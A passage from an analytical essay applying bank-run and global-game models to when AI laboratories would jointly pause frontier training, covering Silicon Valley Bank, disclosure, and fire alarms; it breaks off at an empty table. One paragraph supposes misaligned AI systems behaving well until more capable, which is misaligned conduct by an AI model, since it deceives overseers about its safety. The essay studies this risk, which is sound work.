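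The loss to a laboratory that stops first is uncertain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* takes seriously the industry's objection that a laboratory that slows down may lose commercial leadership to a rival. In its calibration, three racing laboratories get through AI takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. States may fear falling behind more than laboratories do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, even a very alarming private signal might not lead a state to stop first.

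The two cases also differ in which dominance region is hard to justify. A depositor will leave a bank that is certain to fail, whatever the others do. It is harder to justify the region in which conditions are so good that a depositor would stay even if everyone else ran. To do so, Goldstein and Pauzner assume that in the best conditions the investment pays in full even when the bank cashes it in early, or that a large outside investor would buy the bank. For laboratories, the doubtful region is the one in which a laboratory would halt alone. A government that was certain to stop the remaining laboratories if the danger became extreme would serve the same purpose as the outside investor. Goldstein and Pauzner add that without their extra assumption there are several equilibria, but that several standard criteria for choosing among them still pick the same threshold. That is somewhat reassuring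 for the AI case, although they show it only for a bank's payoffs.

Deposit insurance makes it safe to wait, but insurance that encouraged a halt would have to make it safe to move first. Diamond and Dybvig show that patient depositors have no reason to run if the government credibly guarantees their money, and that in the simplest version of the model the government never has to pay. An insurer could encourage a halt by, for example, compensating a laboratory for whatever it lost by halting alone. In the two-laboratory game, full compensation would lower the threshold from 5 to 2, the point at which a joint halt becomes worthwhile. The insurer would pay only if one laboratory's reading was above 2 and the other's was below, but it would still need enough money to make its promise credible. Diamond and Dybvig think governments have an advantage here because they can tax, whereas private insurers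 must hold reserves. The compensation might have to cover the loss of a laboratory's place in the market.

### When customers abandon an AI service

When the actors are customers, the danger can again be a panic. Suppose hundreds of firms use one AI service for their accounts, and a widely read report wrongly claims that the system has been corrupting records. The firms can cancel at a month's notice, but the provider has committed to years of payments for computing power and would not survive losing most of its revenue. Diamond and Dybvig note that any firm can have this problem if its liabilities are more liquid than its assets. Their example is a company whose lenders refuse to renew short-term loans because each expects the others to refuse.

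Suppose also that a firm's payoff is −1 if it switches to another provider, 4 if it stays and the service survives, and −6 if it stays and the service closes without warning. A firm should then leave if it thinks the service has less than a 50% chance of surviving. A firm that can tell from its own logs that the report is false will still leave if it expects enough other firms to believe the report, just as Diamond's depositors may act on a story they know to be wrong. If the provider then closes, the firms will have disrupted their own work to leave a safe system.

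Panic and inaction are thus opposite errors, both caused by fear of what the others will do. In a panic, actors halt when the danger does not justify it, because each fears continuing after the others have halted. Inaction occurs when all would prefer to halt but continue because each fears halting alone. One incident report could produce both errors, if customers abandoned a harmless product while the laboratories went on training its more dangerous successor. A disclosure policy designed only to avoid panic could therefore make inaction worse.

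### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served mainly technology and life-science start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed the failure in less than seven weeks and cautioned that its staff were writing with hindsight. *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the review, reports that the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds. The bonds were unlikely to default, but they lost market value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, compared with 41 percent at other large banks, so most of its customers' money was as exposed as the deposits in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

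The losses were visible for months. Bets against the bank's shares increased from April 2022, and on 22 February 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on its large bond holdings. A comment in the forum discussion *Liquidity vs Solvency in Bank Runs* notes that the bank's annual report for 2022 listed $16.3 billion of equity and, thirty pages later in the notes, $15.2 billion of unrealized losses on bonds that it planned to hold to maturity. On 1 March, one stock analyst rated the shares "sell" and 23 rated them "buy" or "hold". Money and Banking's *The Extraordinary Failures Exposed by Silicon Valley Bank's Collapse* suggests that perhaps the shocking thing is that the large depositors did not run earlier.

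*TIMELINE-Silicon Valley Bank and Fed supervisors* (Saphir, 2023) reports that examiners began to identify problems at the bank soon after a new team took over in the second half of 2021, but that none of their warnings became public before the bank failed. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings by then, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an agreement to make the bank correct its weaknesses, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The review criticizes them for seeking consensus and continuing to gather evidence while the bank deteriorated. Rosengren and Comati (2026) argue more generally that American bank supervision encourages firm action once risks have turned into losses, but not when banks first take them on. The supervisors' delay resembles inaction by laboratories,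 but it is weak evidence about how laboratories would behave, because supervisors had no customers to lose by acting first.

On 8 March, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Another bank, Silvergate, announced the same day that it would close. On 9 March, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. The actual and expected withdrawals together came to about 85 percent of deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. When Washington Mutual failed in 2008, customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days.

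The run also spread to Signature Bank, whose customers withdrew 20 percent of its deposits within hours, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*. Metrick's *The Failure of Silicon Valley Bank and the Panic of 2023* counts three of the four largest bank failures in American history within two months.

The bank's announcement included some bad news, such as a weaker forecast for the year, but the losses on its bonds were not new. However, all the depositors now knew that the bank needed money, and each could assume that the others had noticed. This fits a run driven by depositors' expectations about each other. But the Federal Reserve concludes that the withdrawals reflected fundamental concerns about the bank. Its losses were almost as large as its equity, so some depositors might have left whatever the others did. Nobody observed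 the depositors' private signals, so we cannot tell from this case whether it was a panic in Goldstein and Pauzner's sense.

Silicon Valley Bank's depositors also did not decide independently, unlike those in the model. Many belonged to the same network of venture capital investors and start-ups, and the Federal Reserve describes their withdrawals as coordinated and fuelled by social media. Every depositor in the model also decides only once, at the same moment as the others. The model can explain why depositors bring down a bank they would have preferred to keep, but not why Silicon Valley Bank's depositors stayed for months after the losses became visible and then left within two days.

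## Why can a halt come late and then all at once?

Laboratories could keep training new models through a long series of warnings and then pause within days of one another, much as Silicon Valley Bank's depositors left their money in place through repeated warnings and then rushed to withdraw it. Such a halt can happen because no laboratory holds enough of the evidence, because a small rise in danger leads many laboratories to stop at once, or because each laboratory waits to see what the others do. Sharing test results is a good remedy for the first problem but does not necessarily help with the other two.

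### Evidence scattered among laboratories

Suppose ten laboratories build AI systems of the same design, and each initially thinks the design is equally likely to be misaligned or safe. Each runs one test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, and the tests err independently. Seven tests indicate misalignment and three indicate safety. Each laboratory whose test indicates misalignment is now 70 percent sure that the design is misaligned. If a laboratory halts only when it is at least 90 percent sure, none of the ten halts.

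Anyone who saw all ten results would be much more confident that the design is misaligned. Each alarming result multiplies the odds of misalignment by 7/3, and each reassuring one divides them by the same amount. The three reassuring results cancel three of the alarms, and the remaining four alarms raise the odds from even to (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of about 97 percent. All ten laboratories would therefore halt if they shared their results. If they always shared results, they would halt in 65 percent of the cases in which the design is misaligned and in 1 percent of those in which it is safe, whereas they never halt when each sees only its own test.

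Each laboratory in this example would halt at 90 percent whatever the others did, so none is held back by fear of stopping alone, and a promise that the others would join in would change nothing. The example assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. If the seven alarmed laboratories had all used the same flawed test, their alarms would provide little more evidence than one.

Caplin and Leahy (1994), in *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*, describe how such evidence can come out without anyone agreeing to share it. At first, routine behaviour keeps information of common interest private. Then somebody privately learns enough to change course, which releases information to everyone else, and the others react. The paper applies the model to investment in an industry and outlines applications to bank runs and political upheavals.

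The ten laboratories could go through the same stages, and two new test results in one of them could be enough to stop all ten. While all of them continue training, an alarmed laboratory looks the same from outside as a reassured one. Suppose that one of the alarmed laboratories then runs two more independent tests and both are alarming. It is now 93 percent sure, and it halts. The others know that a laboratory needs to be 90 percent sure to halt, so they infer that it has at least three more alarming results than reassuring ones. This raises the other six alarmed laboratories to 97 percent, and they halt too. The three reassured laboratories are only 84 percent sure after the first halt, but the next six halts make them more than 99 percent sure, so they also halt.

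This chain breaks if the other laboratories can't tell why the first one stopped. If they think it ran short of money or computing power, they learn little about the danger from its halt.

### A small rise in danger

A halt can also be sudden when everyone decides at the same moment and nobody learns from anyone else. The table gives the share of actors halting in the many-actor model, for a cost of halting of 0.7 and three standard deviations of the signal error:

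| Danger level | Share needed | Share halting, error 0.3 | Share halting, error 0.1 | Share halting, error 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 42% | 68% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 56% | 93% | 100% |

The halt takes hold at 0.7 in all three cases, and the noise determines only how abruptly the share rises around that point. The share always rises from 6 percent to 93 percent over three standard deviations of the error, a range of 0.3 in danger when the error is 0.1 but only 0.06 when it is 0.02. Angeletos and colleagues show that in the limit of perfectly accurate private signals, everyone acts on one side of the threshold and nobody on the other. They note that most applications of global games to crises use this near-discontinuity to explain how a small change in conditions can have large effects.

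The model compares levels of danger rather than moments in time. But suppose the danger rises by 0.02 a month, and each month the laboratories decide afresh using only new readings. If the readings have an error of 0.1, the share of laboratories halting takes five months to grow from 6 percent to 30 percent, at which point the halt takes effect for everyone. With an error of 0.02, the same growth takes one month, and almost no laboratories are halting two months before the halt takes effect.

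More accurate private tests therefore make the halt more sudden without lowering the danger level at which it happens. They also make the number of laboratories that have stopped a worse guide to how close the rest are to stopping. An observer who saw no halts at a danger level of 0.64 might conclude that the laboratories were unconcerned, even though they would stop together three months later.

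### Waiting to learn from others

Laboratories that can choose when to halt have a further reason for delay. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) studies firms that may be emerging from a recession. Some firms find a promising investment, which is a sign that conditions have improved, but each firm knows only whether it has found one itself. A firm that has found one can invest now or wait to see whether others invest. If everyone waits, nobody learns anything. A firm's profit does not depend on how many others invest, so firms watch each other only for information.

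In the AI version, an alarming test result replaces the investment opportunity, and halting replaces investing. Suppose two laboratories each have a test that is right 70 percent of the time. Halting brings a gain of 1 if the design is misaligned and a loss of 0.6 whether or not it is. A laboratory that gets an alarming result then expects to gain 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 from halting immediately.

An alarmed laboratory might do better by waiting one period. If the other laboratory is alarmed too, the chance of misalignment is 84 percent, and halting is worth 0.24. If the other is reassured, the two results cancel out, and halting loses 0.1. There is a 58 percent chance that the other is alarmed. If an alarmed rival were sure to halt now, a laboratory that waited, and then halted only if its rival had, would expect about 0.14, or 0.13 if the delay reduces the value by a tenth. Halting at once is worth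 only about 0.1, so the laboratory should wait. But the same is true of its rival, and if both are sure to wait, neither learns anything and each would do better to halt at once.

In equilibrium, each alarmed laboratory halts immediately with 78 percent probability, which makes the other indifferent between halting and waiting. If both are alarmed, there is a 5 percent chance that both wait. Each then takes the other's inaction as a sign that the other's test was reassuring, and neither ever halts. If a period's delay reduces the payoff by only 2 percent, the chance that both wait rises to 8 percent.

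With many players, this produces a long quiet period. According to Ohio State University lecture notes on *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, almost nobody invests at first, because a small fraction of the firms is enough to reveal conditions to the rest. Investment then either surges or collapses. If the firms are patient and very numerous, they almost never invest by mistake, but they may fail to invest when they should. By analogy, AI laboratories that waited for one another would seldom halt over a false alarm but might carry on through a real danger.

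According to the notes, the firms earn no more on average than they would if they could not see one another, because the losses from delay cancel out the gains from watching. Chamley and Gale find that adding players beyond a certain number only increases the number who wait. Faster reactions can even make the outcome worse, because when the time between decisions is very short, the game ends very quickly and a form of herding makes investment collapse.

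Managers may also delay to protect their reputations. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (2018) considers managers who realize that a project is unlikely to pay off but know that scrapping it will make them look less able. They may wait for a recession or an industry-wide shock, when abler managers have to scrap projects too, because the market then finds it harder to tell who is able. A laboratory head who had publicly dismissed a risk could have the same reason to wait for a scandal that affected all laboratories. Several halts soon after such a scandal would therefore be weak evidence that the laboratories had learned anything new about the danger.

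### Waiting for company

The laboratories in Chamley and Gale's model would be willing to halt alone if they were sure of the danger. When a halt succeeds only if enough others join, the option to wait can have the opposite effect. In Dasgupta's (2007) *Coordination and delay in global games*, players can postpone an irreversible decision. Those who wait get accurate private information but a lower payoff. Dasgupta shows that, as the noise vanishes, the option to delay makes coordination failures less common than if everyone had to decide at once.

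His working paper, *Coordination, Learning, and Delay* (2001), uses the same success condition as the many-actor model, with two dates at which to act. Suppose that halting costs 0.3, and that an actor who joins a successful halt late loses a further 0.35, because it shares in the benefits for less time. It therefore gets 0.7 if it halts early and 0.35 if it halts late, and loses 0.3 at either date if the halt fails. When the noise is very small, the halt takes hold at these danger levels:

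| Timing | Equilibrium threshold |
|---|---|
| Everyone must decide at the first date | 0.30 |
| Everyone must decide at the second date | 0.46 |
| A rule assigns half the actors to each date | 0.38 |
| Each actor chooses its own date | 0.21 |

Actors who can wait are more cautious at the first date. They halt then only if they think the halt has at least a 46 percent chance of succeeding, compared with 30 percent if they could not wait. But those who hold back can still join at the second date, after seeing, with a little noise, how many others have halted. At the threshold, 46 percent of actors don't halt at the first date, and 46 percent of those don't halt at the second either. This leaves 21 percent who never halt, which is few enough for the halt to succeed at a danger level of 0.21.

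Assigning the order in advance works less well than a single simultaneous decision, because it ignores which actors are most alarmed. When actors choose for themselves, the most alarmed go first, and their moves inform everyone else. This works only if the penalty for waiting is neither very high nor very low. If it is almost zero, nobody goes first, and the threshold goes back up to 0.30. The benefit is also much smaller when actors lose a lot by halting. When that loss is 0.7, even the best waiting penalty lowers the threshold only from 0.70 to 0.68.

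Dasgupta assumes so many actors that no single one affects what the others learn, so nobody holds back to let others produce the information. With only five or ten laboratories, the others would learn something from each halt, so each laboratory could hold back and let others go first, as in Chamley and Gale.

Waiting can also help in other models. *Strategic Delay in Global Games* (Larson 2016) shows that when the loss from delay is small enough, players can reach the efficient outcome whenever it is "worth waiting for". *Dynamic coordination games* (Gale 1995) finds that with a fixed number of players, coordination failure disappears as the time between moves shrinks to zero. This is almost the reverse of Chamley and Gale's result for short periods. The players in *Dynamic coordination games* know the payoffs and wait only for others to join, whereas Chamley and Gale's players wait for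 information.

Waiting can itself be a signal. In *Coordination via Delay* (Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger, 2020), a player who could take the safer action immediately but holds off signals that it intends to choose the jointly better action later. A laboratory that had the computers ready for a large training run but did not start it might signal the same intention to its rivals, provided they knew it could have started.

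### After a failed halt

The models so far allow only one attempt at a collective halt. Angeletos and colleagues let the many-actor game repeat for as long as the status quo lasts. In each period, every actor gets a new private signal and decides again whether to halt. Actors can't see how many others halted, only that development is still going on, which means that every earlier attempt has failed.

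The first period is the same as the one-shot game, with a single equilibrium. If the halt fails, everyone learns that the danger level is below the first threshold, since otherwise the halt would have succeeded, and everyone knows that the others have learned this too. This rules out the upper dominance region, so from then on it is always an equilibrium for nobody to halt, and the only one unless new information arrives.

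New private signals can make another attempt possible, because they gradually outweigh both the news of the failure and the actors' original beliefs. Suppose that halting costs 0.7 and the true danger level is 0.75 throughout. The actors start out sceptical, with a shared belief centred on 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their first private signals have an error of 0.2. Under these assumptions, the model's equations give the following sequence:

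| Stage | Error in each actor's accumulated evidence | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0.20 | 7% halt, 25% are needed, and the halt fails |
| Quiet phase | From 0.20 down to about 0.045 | Nobody halts |
| Unstable phase | 0.04 | Nobody halts, or 8% halt and fail, or 49% halt and succeed |

The first attempt fails because the scepticism raises the first threshold to 0.84. The quiet phase lasts until the actors' evidence is about twenty times as precise as it was at the start, which takes longer when new evidence arrives more slowly. After that, three equilibria exist, and the model does not determine which one the actors will play. About half of the actors may suddenly halt, although the danger is the same as when only 7 percent did. Angeletos and colleagues call the two phases tranquillity and distress, and a very small improvement in private information can be enough to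 move from one to the other.

A second attempt eventually becomes possible here because the first threshold, 0.84, is above the cost of 0.7. If the actors had first expected a danger level of 1, the first threshold would have been about 0.6. A failed attempt would then have convinced everyone that the danger was below 0.6, and no further attempt could have occurred once their private evidence was precise enough. Actors who start out more alarmed are more willing to halt at first, but a failure discourages them more.

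For sceptical actors like those in the table, the danger level determines whether a halt can succeed, but not whether or when one will. If it is below 0.7, no halt succeeds, however many times the actors try. If it is above 0.7, a shift in expectations may bring about a halt early or late, or a halt may never come. A failed attempt also makes the next one harder, and this effect is greater the more ambitious the attempt was. If a halt that would have succeeded at any danger level above 0.73 fails, everyone learns that the danger is no higher than 0.73.

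Angeletos and colleagues also consider actors who get noisy signals of how many took part in the last attempt. If a failed attempt was large enough, actors may take it as a sign that the status quo is weak, and another attempt may follow at once. An attempt can even become inevitable if the status quo itself weakens, for example because a new generation of AI systems is visibly more dangerous. In the version without such shocks, it always remains possible after the first period that no further attempt happens.

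Defenders of the status quo can lengthen the quiet phase by making attacks more expensive. A central bank does this by raising interest rates, but as speculators learn more, the increases it needs may become so large that it has to give up. Investors who threatened to withdraw from any laboratory that paused might similarly postpone a halt without preventing it.

### When no disaster follows a warning

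Failed halts make the actors in this model less worried only because the model assumes that greater danger makes a halt easier to complete. A halt by a few laboratories might instead fail because investors and governments did not understand the danger. The other laboratories would then learn that development was hard to stop, which would discourage further attempts, but they would have no reason to think their systems safer.

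Warnings that pass without disaster could have a similar effect. Suppose an evaluation causes public alarm, the laboratories continue, and a year later nothing terrible has happened. Everyone can see this and knows that the others can too, so the whole industry can become less worried at the same time, as it does after a failed halt. After several such episodes, a laboratory might need a much more alarming private signal before it expected anyone else to halt.

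A year without a disaster should reassure a laboratory more if a dangerous design would have been likely to cause one. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a design is misaligned. If a misaligned design has a 20 percent chance of causing a visible disaster within a year, and a safe one has none, a year without disaster lowers the laboratory's estimate only to 65 percent. If the chance of disaster is 2 percent, the estimate stays at almost 70 percent. A laboratory that wrongly put that chance at 50 percent would lower its estimate to 54 percent. Misaligned systems that behave well until they are more capable would produce many years without disaster, which laboratories could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

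The theory also predicts a less pronounced cycle when the public evidence is weak. Angeletos and colleagues consider a version where unobserved shocks also affect whether an attempt succeeds, so surviving an attack no longer proves that the status quo is strong. The quiet and unstable phases persist if the shocks are small, but larger shocks or very precise private signals can restore a single equilibrium. AI laboratories would therefore go through these phases only if a year without disaster changed their shared beliefs considerably, whether or not that change was justified.

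### Visible halts and final halts

These results make different assumptions about whether laboratories can see each other's halts and reverse their own. The steep response does not require halts to be visible or irreversible, because everyone decides once, at the same time. Scattered evidence can keep laboratories going whether or not halts are visible, but halts must be visible to release that evidence, as in Caplin and Leahy's model. Chamley and Gale's result and Dasgupta's both require that later movers can observe earlier ones and that a decision to act is final. In the main model of Angeletos and colleagues, halts are invisible, and an actor that halted in one period can choose again in the next. Angeletos and colleagues say they do not address irreversible actions or players large enough to affect the outcome alone.

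Pausing a training run does not fit exactly into any of these categories. Customers notice immediately when a laboratory withdraws a product, but outsiders may learn of a training pause only if the laboratory announces it, and they may learn late. A pause is also easy to reverse if the laboratory keeps its staff and computers. This makes a pause less risky to try, but it also gives rivals less reason to treat it as evidence of serious alarm or to expect it to last.

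If halts were kept secret, an alarmed laboratory in the two-laboratory example would halt at once, because it would gain nothing by waiting when it could not observe its rival. In the ten-laboratory example, however, the other nine laboratories would not notice the first halt and would continue training.

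## How does a public disclosure move the threshold?

When a laboratory publishes an incident report, its rivals learn something about the danger, and they also learn that all the others have read the same report. Knowing that the others have read it can affect a rival's decision to halt (pause the training of new models) more than what the report reveals about the danger.

Suppose a laboratory's own tests give a danger level of 0.9, and a published report, a quarter as precise as those tests, gives 0.5. The laboratory's best estimate is 0.82. It expects the other laboratories' estimates to average 0.76, because they have read the same report and their own tests were probably less alarming. It expects them, in turn, to estimate that average at 0.70. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, prove that each further layer of beliefs about beliefs lies closer to the public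 signal. A laboratory that cares what the others will do therefore gives the report more weight than its accuracy alone would justify.

### Confidential briefings

If a government institute found a dangerous flaw in every laboratory's models, it could brief each laboratory privately. All of them would then know about the danger, but it would not be common knowledge. Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, published in 1989, shows how much that difference can matter.

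In an AI version of the game, two laboratories use the same design, which has a 40 percent chance of being dangerous. Only laboratory A learns whether it is. A laboratory that continues gets 0. If both halt, each gets 1 if the design is dangerous and −1 if it is safe. A laboratory that halts alone gets −2. If the design is dangerous, A's computer automatically emails B's, B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

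If A knows the design is safe, it continues. If B has received nothing, the design is almost certainly safe, so B continues too. Suppose A has sent one email and received no reply. Either its email or B's confirmation got lost. The email is slightly more likely to be the one lost, at 50.25 percent, because B's computer sends a confirmation only if the email arrives. If the email got lost, B has received nothing and continues. If A halted, it would lose 2 with a probability of just over one half and gain at most 1 otherwise, so A continues.

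If B has received one email but no second, it faces the same odds about A, so it also continues. The same reasoning applies after every further email. The laboratories exchange about 100 emails on average before one gets lost, and neither ever halts, although both know that the design is dangerous and each would gain 1 from a joint halt. If A had instead announced its finding on a call that both could be sure the other heard, halting together and continuing together would both have been equilibria.

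It would help if the institute told each laboratory that it was briefing the others, but each would still have to guess whether the others had believed the briefing. Morris and Shin note in their survey that in financial markets, conference calls with hundreds of participants have a larger effect than one-to-one briefings with the same content. They also describe Michael Chwe's study of advertising during the Super Bowl, where the price per viewer is exceptionally high. Chwe found that the advertisers who pay extra for large audiences are those whose products people want more when others buy them, such as computers or beer, but not batteries. This pattern is indirect evidence that common knowledge has a value of its own.

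### Adding a public signal to the many-actor model

In the many-actor model, a halt succeeds if at least a share 1 − θ of the actors join it. Without a public signal, the equilibrium threshold equals the cost of halting, k. Now suppose every actor also sees a public signal z, equal to θ plus a normally distributed error with precision α. *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) sets out this version for attacks on a status quo, following earlier work by Morris and Shin. The derivation below is from that paper, with the danger level in place of the strength of the status quo.

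For a given signal cutoff x*, the share of actors that halt still depends only on their private signals. The critical-share condition is therefore the same as before, Φ(√β(θ* − x*)) = 1 − θ*. Writing Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of Φ, it becomes:

√β(x* − θ*) = Φ⁻¹(θ*)

The indifference condition changes, because the marginal actor now combines two signals. Its estimate of the danger is their average weighted by precision, (βx* + αz)/(α + β), and this estimate has precision α + β. The probability that the halt takes hold must again equal the cost:

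Φ(√(α+β) · [(βx* + αz)/(α+β) − θ*]) = k

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides and multiplying by √(α+β) gives β(x* − θ*) + α(z − θ*) = √(α+β)·Φ⁻¹(k). By the first condition, β(x* − θ*) equals √β·Φ⁻¹(θ*), so:

√β·Φ⁻¹(θ*) + α(z − θ*) = √(α+β)·Φ⁻¹(k)

With α = 0, the equation reduces to θ* = k. The table shows its solutions for a cost of 0.7, private signals with an error of 0.5 (β = 4) and a published report with an error of 1 (α = 1):

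| Public signal z | Equilibrium threshold θ* | Signal cutoff x* |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

A reassuring report raises the threshold, which delays a halt if the danger is increasing. At a true danger level of 0.75, a halt needs 25 percent of the actors to succeed. Without a report, 34 percent halt, so the halt succeeds. If a report with a reading of 0.5 comes out first, only 23 percent halt, so the halt fails.

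Only a public reading above about 0.82 brings the threshold below 0.70. A public reading of 0.70 raises the threshold slightly, to 0.73, because the marginal actor without a report has a private reading of 0.96, and the public reading lowers that actor's estimate of the danger. The break-even point is about 0.82 rather than 0.96 because the report also makes everyone's estimate more certain, so an actor that needs a 70 percent chance of success will halt at a lower estimate. If halting cost only 0.3, any public reading above about 0.18 would lower the threshold.

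Without a public signal, the threshold in this model does not depend on β. Confidential briefings that gave each actor extra evidence with its own independent error, raising β from 4 to 5, would therefore leave the threshold at 0.70. A public report as precise as that extra evidence can move the threshold a long way in either direction.

When the report's reading rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the signal cutoff falls by 0.53. If actors used the report only to update their estimates of the danger, and expected a halt to take hold at the same danger level as before, the cutoff would fall by 0.25. The rest of the fall occurs because each actor expects the others to be more willing to halt. The total fall is about 2.1 times the fall from updated estimates alone, a ratio Morris and Shin call the publicity multiplier.

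A public report can move the threshold substantially by changing beliefs about others, even when it has almost no value as evidence of the danger. Suppose private tests have an error of 0.01 and the report has an error of 0.1. The report then accounts for only 1 percent of each actor's estimate of the danger. Yet raising its reading from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.65. With such accurate tests, an actor at the cutoff has little idea whether it is more or less alarmed than its peers, and the report shifts every actor's guess slightly in the same direction.

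### When a report is accurate enough to bring back several outcomes

The equation always has a solution, but it may have more than one, because a higher θ* increases the first term on the left and decreases the second. The first term increases at a rate of √β divided by the density of the standard normal distribution at Φ⁻¹(θ*). That density is never greater than 1/√(2π), so the rate is never less than √β·√(2π). The second term decreases at the rate α. If α is no greater than √β·√(2π), the left side never falls as θ* rises and there is exactly one solution, whatever the report's reading. The condition for a single threshold is therefore:

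α/√β ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.51

The ratio in the table above is 0.5. Suppose instead that the report is more precise than the private tests, with α = 4 and β = 1, so that the ratio is 4. With a cost of 0.7 and a public reading of 0.8, thresholds of about 0.03, 0.52 and 0.97 all satisfy the equation. At a true danger level of 0.8, a halt needs 20 percent of the actors. More than 99 percent halt if they expect the lowest threshold, and 2 percent halt if they expect the highest, so either expectation proves correct. Economists usually disregard the middle solution because a small change in expectations leads away from it.

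In this example, several thresholds exist only for readings between about 0.70 and 0.88. Below this range the only threshold is 0.99 or higher, and above it the only threshold is 0.01 or lower. A slightly different reading in an accurate report could therefore turn a nearly impossible halt into a nearly certain one.

Angeletos and Werning explain that actors find it hard to predict one another when each relies on private information. When a public signal is much more accurate than the private ones, everyone forms nearly the same estimate, so if they also share an expectation, each can predict what the others will do.

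The public signal does not have to be more accurate than the private ones for this to happen. These are the largest errors in a report that still allow several thresholds for some readings:

| Error in private tests | Error in the report |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.063 |
| 0.001 | 0.020 |

*Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games* (Hellwig, 2002) shows that as public and private signals both become more precise, the equilibria approach those under common knowledge if the variance of the public signal shrinks at more than half the rate of the private variance. For example, if the variance of the private tests falls by a factor of 100, the variance of the public report only needs to fall by more than a factor of 10.

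Very accurate private tests therefore lead to a single threshold only if public information stays comparatively poor. If laboratories pooled and published all their results, they could leave almost no doubt about the danger, and both a joint halt and a continued race could then be equilibria over a wide range of danger levels. The laboratories could halt much earlier than in the model without a public signal, but nothing would guarantee that they did.

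### Fire alarms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which John Darley and Bibb Latané let white smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of the people who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. If people in groups of three had acted independently, someone would have reported it in more than 98 percent of the groups, but someone did so in only three of the eight.

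Yudkowsky argues that people do not want to look frightened, and each takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weak evidence of a fire, but it creates common knowledge that people can leave without embarrassment. He expects no development in AI to do the same for AGI before it arrives, so people who wait for one will wait too long.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replied that fire alarms don't reliably work like this even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a participant surrounded by actors who ignored the smoke stayed seated while an alarm rang. Grace suggests that when alarms do work, it may be because they give cautious people an excuse to leave, or evidence to cite instead of a personal guess. Weaker signals can also do these things to varying degrees. She points out that there was no single moment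 when it became acceptable to worry about the ozone hole, climate change or recombinant DNA. Evidence accumulated, discussion grew, and some people risked embarrassment by speaking early. One reader objected that there is little evidence of people coordinating well ahead of a disaster in this way, and cited the response to COVID-19.

Each position fits a different part of the model. If public evidence is weak enough that only one threshold is possible, every new report moves that threshold a little, much as Grace describes. In that case, an event that contained no information about the danger would change nothing, however many people saw it. If several thresholds are possible, such an event could move everyone from one to another, provided all the actors expected it to. Economists call these events sunspots, and Morris and Shin mention them as the extreme case of a public signal that only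 coordinates actors' behavior.

Yudkowsky's kind of alarm therefore works only where a joint halt is already an equilibrium but the laboratories are stuck in the one where they all race. It would have no effect on laboratories that prefer to race whatever their rivals do, as some race models assume. The model also leaves out embarrassment, although a laboratory head's fear of looking foolish could be part of what a laboratory loses by halting alone.

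### Can publication do harm?

Morris and Shin argue that better public information can make society worse off. In their model, each person chooses a number and wants it to be close to both the true state of the world and other people's numbers, with weight r on matching the others. Matching is zero-sum, so only closeness to the truth matters for society. For laboratories, the number might be how much each slows down.

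In equilibrium, people give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β(1 − r)). Suppose that private signals have precision 16, the public signal has precision 1, and r is 0.75. Accuracy alone would justify a weight of about 6 percent on the public signal, but people give it 20 percent. The average squared distance from the truth is 0.0625 without the public signal and 0.08 with it. Errors in private signals tend to cancel across the population, whereas an error in the public signal pushes everyone the same way. Morris and Shin stress that each person behaves rationally. They mention that Australia began publishing its trade figures quarterly instead of monthly because noise in the monthly figures made markets too volatile.

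A small improvement in public information does harm in this model only if β(2r − 1)(1 − r) is greater than α. Since (2r − 1)(1 − r) is never more than one eighth, private information has to be more than eight times as precise as public information. Svensson (2006) argued in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information* that the result favours transparency, because more public information is good except in very special circumstances. People are better off with public information than without it, even if it is only as precise as private information. In the example, a public signal with a precision of 16 reduces the average squared error to 0.0425. In a reply with the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong call Svensson's comment an important contribution that opens the debate on how large the effect is in practice.

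The special circumstances may be less rare for AI than for monetary policy. A signal eight times as precise has an error about a third as large, and a laboratory's logs could easily be that much better than an early press account of an incident. But the result does not carry over directly, because a joint halt is worth something to all the laboratories, so their gains from matching decisions do not come only at one another's expense.

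The many-actor model gives a more relevant test. The table shows how often a halt succeeds at different levels of true danger, for a cost of 0.7 and private signals with an error of 0.5. Both reports are accurate on average, and each produces a single threshold whatever its reading.

| True danger level | No report | Report with an error of 1 | Report with an error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
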